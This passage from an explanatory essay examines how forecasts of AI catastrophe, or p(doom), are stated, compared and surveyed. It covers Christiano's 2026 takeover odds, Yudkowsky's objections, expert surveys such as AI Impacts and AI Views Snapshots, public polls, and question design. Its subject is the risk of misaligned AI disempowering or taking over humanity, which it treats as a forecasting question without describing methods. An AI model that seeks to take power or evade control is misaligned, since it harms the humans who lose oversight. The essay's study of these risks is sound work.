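Christiano gave more figures in 2026. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". In November he gave three public lectures and a long podcast interview. Patel (2026) summarizes the interview in *Paul Christiano*, including his one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for a takeover itself in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover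 risk next year at about 10%*, and EconoTimes reports his three-year estimate in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Wilkins (2026) quotes another figure from a lecture in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

| Figure | Event | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | AI exists that could overthrow the government | One year | Nobody slows down |
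| About 10% | AI takes over | One year | None |
| "Maybe 20 percent" | Misaligned AI leaves a listener dead, enslaved or hit by collateral damage | One year | None |
| Near 50% | AI takes over | Three years | The labs take no proactive steps |

The 10% and the 20% are compatible, since an AI can do a lot of damage without taking over. But the figures are easy to mix up. In the lecture, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". Wilkins opens the article by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Wilkins drops the condition, adds a time frame that Christiano had attached to a different number, and turns his estimate for the most reckless path into a best case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition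 but gives no time frame, and replaces the takeover with things ending "disastrously".

Christiano seems to have become little more worried about alignment between 2023 and 2026, even though he gave a figure of 22% in the first year and 50% in the second. In the discussion of his 2023 post, he had already guessed a 50% chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build if nobody made any effort to avoid it. The "coin flip" from 2026 is about the same estimate, allowing for differences between "no effort" and "as quickly as we can". His timelines seem to have changed much more. In 2022 he gave a singularity a 15% chance by 2030, and by November 2026 he thought AI able to overthrow the government might be a year away.

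### Yudkowsky's objections and the replies

Yudkowsky, who many people assume invented p(doom), wishes they would stop using it. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading AI timelines at parties, and then they started trading p(doom) instead. One critic traced the habit to Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number.

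Two people can agree on how much a research project improves the odds of survival while disagreeing completely about whether humanity will survive. Doubling odds of 1 to 99 raises the probability of survival by only about one percentage point, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%. In log-odds, both are a gain of one bit. Another critic of p(doom) imagines a lifelong pessimist who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of doom, then learns of a promising alignment technique and counts it as 11-to-1 evidence for survival. The odds of doom fall to 9 to 1, so the pessimist's p(doom) is now 90%. That still sounds like despair, and someone who hears only the number won't learn about the technique from it.

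Yudkowsky has five objections to using a single probability of doom, or p(doom). The probability should depend on what people do about AI. People with the same number may have "wildly different models" of how AI works. The numbers are rough, and forcing intuitions into numbers may distort the intuitions. Most people have no training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. And p(doom) has become a kind of astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

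Even defenders of the number mostly accept that it should depend on what people do. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls the probability of an AI takeover a "totally reasonable" thing to ask about, and thinks it would be crazy never to give an estimate when discussing the risk. But the commenter finds it more useful to estimate the probability of a bad outcome given certain facts about misalignment and a particular plan for dealing with it. Without such conditions, a low number can be seriously misleading. Some people have a low p(doom) because they think charging ahead would be so dangerous that humanity will surely slow down. A listener who hears only the number can't tell them from people who see no reason to slow down.

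The worry about very different models resembles the problem with Maria and Tom, who both answered "halfway". Another commenter compares p(doom) to an average. Two people who both report an average of seven will probably assume they agree, although the lists of numbers behind their averages may have nothing in common. Before they spoke, they at least knew they were ignorant of each other's views. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts well-known people by whether they think outside controls on AI would be enough. That explains more than the number alone, but the groups run from "tractable" to "near-certain", so they still combine a reason with a level of alarm. None of the groups fits someone who thinks outside controls would fail but AI will be friendly anyway.

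Clearly defined probabilities can reveal disagreements that a single p(doom) hides. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If that extinction counts as doom, it makes up at least 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, of the doom he expects. For Christiano in 2023, the share was at most 20 ÷ 46, or 43%, and probably well below that, because his 20% was for the death of "most humans" rather than everyone, and powerful AI might arrive too late to cause extinction by 2050. Buterin thought doom less likely than Christiano did, but expected it to be worse and come earlier if it happened. Readers couldn't work this out from "12%" and "46%", or from words alone, which is a good reason to keep using numbers despite Yudkowsky's concern about distorting intuitions.

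Some defenders also think vagueness is easy to fix, since anyone who asks for a p(doom) can define it. This works when people notice that a definition is missing, which Alice and Bob didn't. Most people realize that "I'm worried about AI" is vague and ask what it means, but "40%" sounds precise enough that they may not ask.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues more modestly that a rough number shows where a disagreement lies. If someone at a leading AI company says less than 1%, the post's author assumes they don't know the arguments and explains the danger. If they say 80%, the author talks about what people in their position should do. Either answer also makes it natural to ask "why?". The author concedes that the number isn't very useful between two people who know the subject well, who should instead discuss how the world might survive.

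Shapira asks guests for their p(doom) on his podcast, and estimates that the answer gives him about one bit of useful information. He mainly wants to know whether a guest is somewhere between 10% and 90%. More than a third of guests aren't, either because they are far more confident or because they dispute the idea of such probabilities. If exactly a third weren't, the average information from learning which group a guest belongs to would be

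−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

so his estimate is about right. A bit is worth having for a question that takes five seconds, but it leaves most of a guest's views unknown.

A different criticism is that the number can never turn out to be wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the mortality tables that John Graunt compiled in 17th-century London, which anyone could check against parish records. If someone says 30% and AI goes well, they can point to the other 70%. Good forecasters earn trust through hundreds of short-term predictions about familiar kinds of events, but that record is little evidence of how well they can predict an event that has never happened. *Not Even Wrong* recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive.

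This is mostly right about p(doom) without a date, but too strong for estimates like Christiano's 10% for a single year. If no takeover happens that year, a sceptic who said almost 0% scores only log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits, better than he does. But if he repeated the forecast for ten years, the chance of no takeover in that time would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, by his own figures. If none happened, an observer who had trusted both equally at the start should then trust the sceptic almost three times as much. This check can only count against the pessimist, since nobody is likely to be comparing forecasts after a takeover.

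### Splitting the number in two

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* proposes asking for two probabilities. One is the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. The other is the chance of doom all things considered. The gap between them shows how much someone expects humanity to improve on what it is doing now.

Suppose Dana thinks present methods have a 95% chance of leading to doom, but also sees an 80% chance that governments will step in and remove the danger. Her p(doom) is 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. Eli thinks present methods have a 19% chance of leading to doom and expects nothing to change, so his p(doom) is also 19%. News that governments had lost interest would alarm Dana, but Eli would hardly care.

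One objection is that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence. An answer that assumes present techniques could therefore greatly overstate the danger, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway. Wilkins's treatment of the coin flip suggests that this worry is justified.

The condition is also hard to define. Christiano first put the chance of a takeover at 50% with no policy effort, compared with 22% with realistic efforts. He then restricted the 50% to AI systems built by people, for which his figure with realistic efforts was 15%. He thought the chance might be 80–90% if people never made any effort. He added that "no effort" might not be fully coherent, since it's hard to separate policy from the ordinary precautions of a company that wants its product to work. A survey would have to name particular measures, such as an international ban on training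 larger models before a certain date.

It is easier to split doom into separate outcomes. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asks respondents to estimate the chance, given AGI, of disempowerment without mass loss of life separately from the chance of more violent outcomes, and then to choose an overall p(doom). Alice and Bob would have discovered their misunderstanding at once by comparing their separate estimates.

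### Asking which policy would be enough

Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One person who tried to answer assumed that AGI is achievable, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that reliably aligning it is impossible. If AGI would take far larger models than today's, this person wanted a permanent global halt that China and the United States would enforce by military treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, they thought perhaps no policy could work. From this answer, unlike from a percentage, a listener can learn what the person believes about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and tractability, and which discovery would change their mind.

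Other readers couldn't work out what the question meant by "minimum" and "necessary". A policy is sufficient if it would prevent extinction, and necessary if nothing else would. If a treaty and a technical breakthrough would each be enough, neither is necessary, and the question has no answer. "Minimum" adds nothing to "necessary". One commenter suggested asking instead for a minimal sufficient policy, of which there can be several. Such a policy would stop working if any part of it were removed.

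It's also unclear who is supposed to carry out the policy, which might be a treaty organization, American regulators or the staff of the leading AI companies. And "prevent" sounds absolute, although any real policy only makes extinction less likely. Readers guessed at different thresholds. One thought the policy had to bring the risk down to about the background risk of nuclear war. Another thought it had to remove AI extinction from civilization's top priorities. A third remembered Yudkowsky saying elsewhere that he would accept any solution with a 50% chance of doom or less. A defender compared these objections to quibbling over whether replacing a broken hinge will fix a door, and someone replied that predicting the future is vastly harder than fixing doors. For example, nobody in 1875 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years.

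Short answers can also be ambiguous. "Nothing" could mean that no policy is needed, which is the most hopeful answer, or that no policy would work, which is the most hopeless. A better question might be "What could governments do that would bring the chance of human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and how likely are they to do it?" It is longer and still hard to answer, but two people would at least be answering the same question.

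### Dahlgren's five questions

Long questionnaires, such as AI Views Snapshots, cover many more beliefs than anyone could discuss over a drink. Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, wanted questions that would suit a cocktail party, and suggests five:

- In what year will AI bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution?
- If there is no further regulation, how likely is it that AI gradually disempowers humanity before 2050?
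- Do the main risks come from bad actors who use AI, or from AI systems that seek to eliminate humanity?
- How heavily should governments regulate AI development?
- Should all leading AI companies have to open-source their models?

The question about disempowerment specifies an event, a period and a condition, which makes it much better than p(doom). It also works well alongside the question about timelines. If someone answers "5%" only because they don't expect powerful AI until 2060, their answer about timelines will make that clear.

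The question about the source of the danger works less well, because it forces a choice between two complicated stories. Gradual disempowerment needn't involve an AI that seeks to eliminate anyone, so people who worry about the outcome in one question may find no suitable answer in the next. None of the questions covers takeoff speed, and they cover alignment difficulty only indirectly. The last two questions are about what people want rather than what they expect.

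Dahlgren turns each answer into a number from −1 to 1 and would use the first three questions as the axes of a chart. Maria and Tom, who disagreed about everything, would be in different places on it because they have very different timelines. Averaging the answers would again merge separate beliefs into one number, which the questions were meant to avoid.

### Two camps, and whether policy follows from belief

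Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, proposes sorting people by policy alone. He divides the community into Camp A, which wants to race to superintelligence safely because somebody will build it anyway, and Camp B, which doesn't want anyone to race. The camps disagree about what to do even though, as he points out, members of both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2025 Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and none did.

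Not signing the new statement doesn't put someone in Camp A. One commenter, who works at OpenAI, thought a ban would drive development into secrecy. Another had signed the 2023 statement and liked part of the new one, but objected to making its policy depend on public support. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that only fear for their career kept them from signing. Several people also rejected the choice between two camps. One wants governments to try hard for global coordination while researchers prepare for a rushed race, and thinks a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls the division counterproductive. Others complained that asking people which side they are on encourages them to pick one and defend it.

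A simple model shows why people with the same p(doom) can want different policies. Let d₀ be the probability of catastrophe without a pause and d₁ the probability with one. Let L be how bad the catastrophe would be and C the cost of pausing, in the same units. A pause is worthwhile if

(d₀ − d₁) × L > C

Suppose an AI catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and a pause in AI development as a loss of 5, so people support a pause if they think it would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by more than 5. Ruth thinks a pause would lower the risk from 25% to 15%, a gain of 10, so she supports it. Sam also puts the risk at 25%, but he expects companies to continue in secret and the risk to fall only to 24%. His gain is 1, so he opposes the pause. Vera puts the risk at only 8% but thinks a pause would cut it to 1%. Her gain is 7, so she supports the pause, although she is much less worried than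 Sam.

In the model, a very low p(doom) can be enough to predict someone's position on a pause, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% could gain at most 0.1 percentage points of safety, and should oppose a pause whatever else they believe. Shapira hosted a debate between Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball that became much clearer to him once Tegmark put his number above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. He thinks those numbers explain most of their disagreement about policy. A high p(doom) still leaves open what someone should do. Wilkins asks why researchers who think their company's products could wipe out humanity don't spend every waking hour ripping out the wires. Christiano's answer is that he joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the company could significantly reduce the risk. He also wants the labs to pause work on better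 algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Someone with the same numbers who thought the board had no influence might have joined a protest against the company instead.

People with very different beliefs could also sign the same statement. Suppose an open letter accused an AI company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. A safety researcher might sign because they think the race is dangerous, and someone who wants AI to advance faster might sign because a company that keeps building doesn't seem to believe its own warnings. Both would agree that the company is being inconsistent, but the researcher would want it to slow down, while the other signer would want it to drop the warnings. The letter is easier for both to sign because it addresses one company's conduct and doesn't commit them to a general policy. A signature alone wouldn't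 show whether someone's p(doom) was above 90% or close to zero.

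## Questionnaires that ask about each belief separately

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, complained that people arguing about AI on Twitter mostly wanted to know which tribe someone belonged to. He thought these arguments would go better with more probabilities and fewer slogans, so he made AI Views Snapshots, a one-page chart of statements about AI that people could fill in and post. Respondents mark how likely they think each statement is and which other answers a reasonable and informed person could give, which shows how much disagreement they can tolerate.

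### AI Views Snapshots

Most of the statements are about STEM+ AI, meaning AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Using this term avoids some of the arguments about what counts as AGI. The table groups the statements, slightly shortened, by the beliefs they mainly measure.

| Statement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| It is physically impossible ever to build STEM+ AI | Timelines |
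| STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 | Timelines |
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2100 | Timelines |
| Within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will be able to disempower humanity | Mainly takeoff speed |
| The first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months | Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty |
| Within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will disempower humanity | Takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and tractability |
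| With enough technical knowledge, people could build vastly superhuman AIs that reliably produce very good outcomes | Alignment difficulty |
| Researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time | Alignment difficulty, timelines and tractability |
| Technical research does more than policy work to prevent AI catastrophes | Tractability |
| Governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably | Tractability |
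| If AI wipes out humanity and colonizes the universe, the future will go at least as well as if humanity had survived | Values |
| It would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy never to build STEM+ AI | Values |

The chart separates what AIs will be able to do from what they will do. Since AIs can't disempower humanity without being able to, the two answers are related:

P(AIs disempower humanity) = P(they are able to) × P(they do it, if they are able to)

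One respondent put the chance that AIs will be able to disempower humanity towards the lower end of 1–50%, but the chance that they will do it below 1%, because he thinks alignment is very easy. If his figures were 20% and 1%, he would give AIs that could take power a 5% chance of doing so. Another respondent doubted that AIs would be able to disempower humanity, since being good at science doesn't make an AI good at persuading people. Both sound calm, but evidence that AIs are becoming more persuasive would matter more to the second.

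The charts can also quickly show two people where they disagree most. When Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, posted one, another respondent saw at once that they differed most on whether researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem in time and whether governments would be reasonable. Tang, who was much more confident of both, replied that policymakers were taking the risk more seriously and that a specific harm to society could speed this up. The other respondent agreed that policymakers were taking it more seriously, but expected powerful AI to arrive before they took it seriously enough. So part of their disagreement about governments was about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

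Tang's chart also exposed a problem with Bensinger's definition of STEM+ AI, which compared AI with human scientists without saying from which year. Tang gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 but only a 1% chance of existing by 2100. Normally the chance can't fall, because anything that exists by 2035 also exists by 2100. But Tang expected human scientists to improve so much by 2100, by working together better, that AI would no longer beat the best of them. Naming a fixed standard, such as the best scientists of 2023, would have prevented this. Still, the chart was more useful here than a single question would have been, because the odd pair of answers led someone to ask for an explanation.

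One reader noticed a more serious defect in the statement about three months, which can be true only if takeoff is fast and the AI is misaligned. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 90% likely, and would have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI, should answer 9%. Someone with those two probabilities reversed should give the same answer. The reader suggested asking only about the speed of takeoff, given STEM+ AI. The reader was also unsure whether a well-meaning AI that took over and created a utopia would have "disempowered" humanity.

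Other respondents struggled with "disempower" too. One decided that humanity keeps its power as long as most governments collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy use serves ends that specific humans want. They also pointed out that if power means using human abilities mainly to improve humanity's long-term prospects, humanity has never had it.

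The statement about AI colonizing the universe shows how far apart two readings can be. A commenter imagined that a future with only AIs has a 1% chance of being great and is otherwise mediocre, while a human future has a 40% chance of being great. If the question is whether the AI future would be great, the answer is 1%. If it is whether the AI future would turn out at least as well as the human one, and the two outcomes are independent, the answer is

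0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 60%

because two mediocre futures count as equally good. And if the question is which future is better on average, the human one certainly is.

People can have different reasons for an answer that everyone reads the same way. Bensinger thought it about 90% likely that technical research would do less than policy work to prevent catastrophe. This worried one reader, because MIRI was known for technical research, and the reader asked whether Bensinger thought there was too little time left or that alignment research was unlikely to succeed at all. Another reader thought the chart had left out a common source of disagreement, that people who aren't worried about AI often expect far more money and effort to go into safety before AGI arrives. That reader proposed adding a statement that the number of full-time technical safety researchers would grow tenfold by 2030.

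The charts can't show what most people in the field think, because the respondents chose to take part and could look at other people's answers before giving their own. Bensinger put his own answers behind a link and advised people who didn't want to be influenced by them to answer first.

### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

Bensinger had run a more formal survey two years earlier. As Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, explains, it went to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. There were 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons:

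- humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research
- AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended

The median answer was 20% for too little research and 30% for AI systems not doing what people intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

Respondents were told in a note to compare the real future with one in which humanity puts a huge effort into safety research, such as 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI. The research question therefore measures how much of the danger respondents think such an effort would remove. This is close to tractability, though no real programme could be that large. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a high probability for misbehaving AI and a low one for too little research, since even 200 years of research wouldn't help.

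Four of the respondents whose comments Bensinger published gave 50% for AI systems not doing what people intended, but their answers for too little technical research were 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. If each had reported only a 50% p(doom), a funder might have assumed that they all saw the same need for technical research. The respondent who answered 20% explained that a lot depends on how companies deploy AI, which they didn't count as technical research. Another, who gave 90% for misbehaving AI and 20% for too little research, thought enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

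Some of the differences came from the wording. The person who gave 10% for research had included futures in which AI never becomes advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes. On a narrower reading, their 50% for misbehaving AI would have been about 15%. Another person couldn't tell whether "drastically less than it could have been" covered a wonderful future that might have been better still, or only a disaster, so they gave an answer in between. A third pointed out that some people who deploy AI have bad intentions, and that an AI that ignores those people could be an improvement.

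Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one about research. In the survey, 11 of 19 did (58%). He thought opinion in the field had probably shifted, but also that he should have been less confident. With only 19 people, the share among all such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to nearly 80%, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, and Bensinger warned that some knew he worked at MIRI and that he considered the risk high, which could have affected both who replied and what they said.

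### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger and less specialized group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 2022 and 2023 surveys. In October 2023 the team invited about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

That round is now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from early 2026, treats the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The figures are therefore better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what researchers expect now.

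Grace and colleagues asked about timelines in two ways. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Anyone with consistent beliefs should describe the same curve either way. But the group given fixed probabilities estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the group given fixed years estimated a 50% chance within 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out.

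The name of the milestone mattered even more. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation, or nearly so. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116.

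Grace and colleagues don't know why. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to predict when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question had no such list, and it alone told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have imagined companies actually replacing their workers, although both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption". The 2026 review makes this mistake when it says the date is later because full automation also requires economic deployment, and hurried respondents probably could make it too.

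The date 2047 is also easy to misunderstand. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves:

F(y) = (F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)) ÷ n

where Fᵢ(y) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI by year y. The combined forecast is the year in which F reaches 50%. If three people gave 95%, 45% and 10% for 2047, the average would be 50%, although only one of them thought HLMI more likely than not by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the choice of curve and the way of combining the curves require judgement.

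The team wrote three versions of a question about extinction and gave each respondent one at random. Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
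| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI has extremely bad effects, "e.g. human extinction", assuming it exists | 5% | 38% |

The question about losing control of AI had the higher median in both 2022 and 2023, although it should have had the lower one because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The difference looks larger than it is because most people choose round numbers. When the share who give at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%, the median rises from 5% to 10%. The last row had the lowest share, even though its outcome is the broadest and people could assume that HLMI exists. Perhaps people gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

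AI Impacts argues that the main result is robust, since every version had a median of at least 5%. That seems right for the modest claim of "at least 5%", but smaller differences between groups or years could easily come from the wording. It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts notes that some respondents wrote about other risks, so a headline about the "risk of extinction" may mislead readers the way Alice and Bob misled each other about "doom".

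Enthusiasm for the subject doesn't seem to explain the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and each person could earn $50. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%.

The format of the answer may be a bigger problem. In a 2023 survey of members of the public, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, this is a 750,000-fold difference. AI Impacts replies that an AI researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. But members of the public did answer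 5% when asked for a percentage, which weakens this reply. A better reply is that researchers who have thought more about AI's effects give similar or somewhat higher numbers, and that only one study has found such a large effect.

The survey also covered takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Its typical respondent thought there was about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. On alignment, respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out a request literally, even if the result isn't what people want. Of those who answered, 57% thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI.

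Newer studies of researchers cover different questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but disagreed about when and about how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its recurring panel about AGI timelines again in June 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

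*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% wanted slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the 2023 question was about which speed of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Someone could answer "slower" and still oppose any policy to slow progress.

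### Polls of the American public

Most people have never heard of takeoff speed, so pollsters ask about feelings, harms and speed in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys, including ones by Pew and Quinnipiac University, and cites a later Quinnipiac poll about human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

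| Poll in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| AP-NORC, October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

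The share of Americans who are worried about AI is 52%, 55%, 64% or 73%, depending on the question. These figures are compatible because someone who thinks AI will do more good than harm can still think it is developing too fast, or be somewhat concerned about survival.

The most alarming topic produced the highest figure, partly because the question set a low bar. Roser reasonably concludes from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1% could be very concerned because so much is at stake. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty with their questions about worrying scenarios, since a researcher might call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. Another poll came closer to asking about the size of the risk. About two-thirds of Americans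 saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

Answers about speed don't show much about which policy someone wants either. Someone who says "too fast" might want new safety rules, a slower pace or a complete halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll that separated slowing down from stopping and found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

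Offering a middle answer also changes the results. Pew offered one, and 9% of people gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac's question about harm didn't, and 34% did. If the same people had answered both polls, about two-thirds of Pew's middle group would have had to choose "more good" to account for the gap. The questions differ too much to be sure that this is what happened, since a person can feel uneasy about something they expect to be useful. But it would be risky to assume that everyone who chose "equally concerned and excited" is halfway between the other two groups.

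The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Different samples and dates may explain part of the difference between these gaps, but a Republican who is only slightly more concerned than excited counts in Pew's figure and not in YouGov's.

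Pew Research Center's question may also miss changes among people who are already worried. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and between 50% and 52% in every year since. Someone who went from mildly worried in 2023 to terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer throughout.

The way a survey recruits people can also cause error. Roser includes only surveys that chose people at random, and leaves out polls of online panels that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

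### Pretesting, order, length and "not sure"

The simplest way to find a misleading question is to watch someone answer it. AI Impacts asked test respondents to explain aloud, as they took the survey, how they understood each question and reached an answer. A few such readers would probably have noticed that the Snapshots statement about three months combines speed with misalignment, because one reader noticed it soon after Bensinger posted the chart. Testing doesn't catch everything, though. The gap between HLMI and full automation has appeared in every round since 2016. AI Impacts kept both questions because asking in several ways shows how much an answer depends on the wording, and changing them would have made the rounds harder to compare.

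Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. Asking about extinction first may make every later danger seem more serious, and starting with job losses may lead people to think of AI mainly as an economic problem. Designers can put general questions before specific ones, or give random groups different orders and compare the answers. In 2023, half of the AI Impacts respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Small changes in wording don't always affect answers. The team added bias in AI systems to a list of examples of safety research for half of the respondents, and it made no difference to how highly they thought society should prioritize such research.

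People also need a way to say that they don't know. Eileen Yam of Pew said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that Pew's surveys often offer "Not sure" as an answer, and that up to about a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI. Without that option, some people guess, and when asked for a probability they may write 50% just because they have no idea. A survey of experts could ask for a best guess and, separately, how much thought they have given the subject. This keeps uncertain people in the sample and lets readers check whether their answers differ from everyone else's.

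People abandon long surveys or answer them carelessly. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* took about 15 minutes, and 73% of those who started it finished. In 2023, 95% did. To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only 5% to 50% of the respondents, chosen at random. Random selection doesn't bias the average answer to any question, but it makes it harder to find out which beliefs go together. If two questions each go to a separately chosen 10% of 2,778 people, only about 28 people answer both. A correlation from 28 people has a margin of error of almost 0.4 in either direction, too wide to tell a weak link from a fairly strong one. If everyone answered both, the margin would be about 0.04. A survey meant to show whether people who expect AI soon also expect a fast takeoff and a hard alignment problem should therefore ask everyone those few questions and use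 random selection only for the rest.

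## Breaking the risk into a chain of conditional probabilities

Even a good questionnaire leaves open how a person's separate beliefs add up to a risk. A chain of conditional probabilities answers this by multiplication. It lists the things that would all have to happen for a catastrophe, and asks how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened. For three events the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

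The rule is a theorem and holds for any events in any order. If a chain gives a bad answer, the problem is the choice of steps or the numbers people put into it.

### Bengio's four statements

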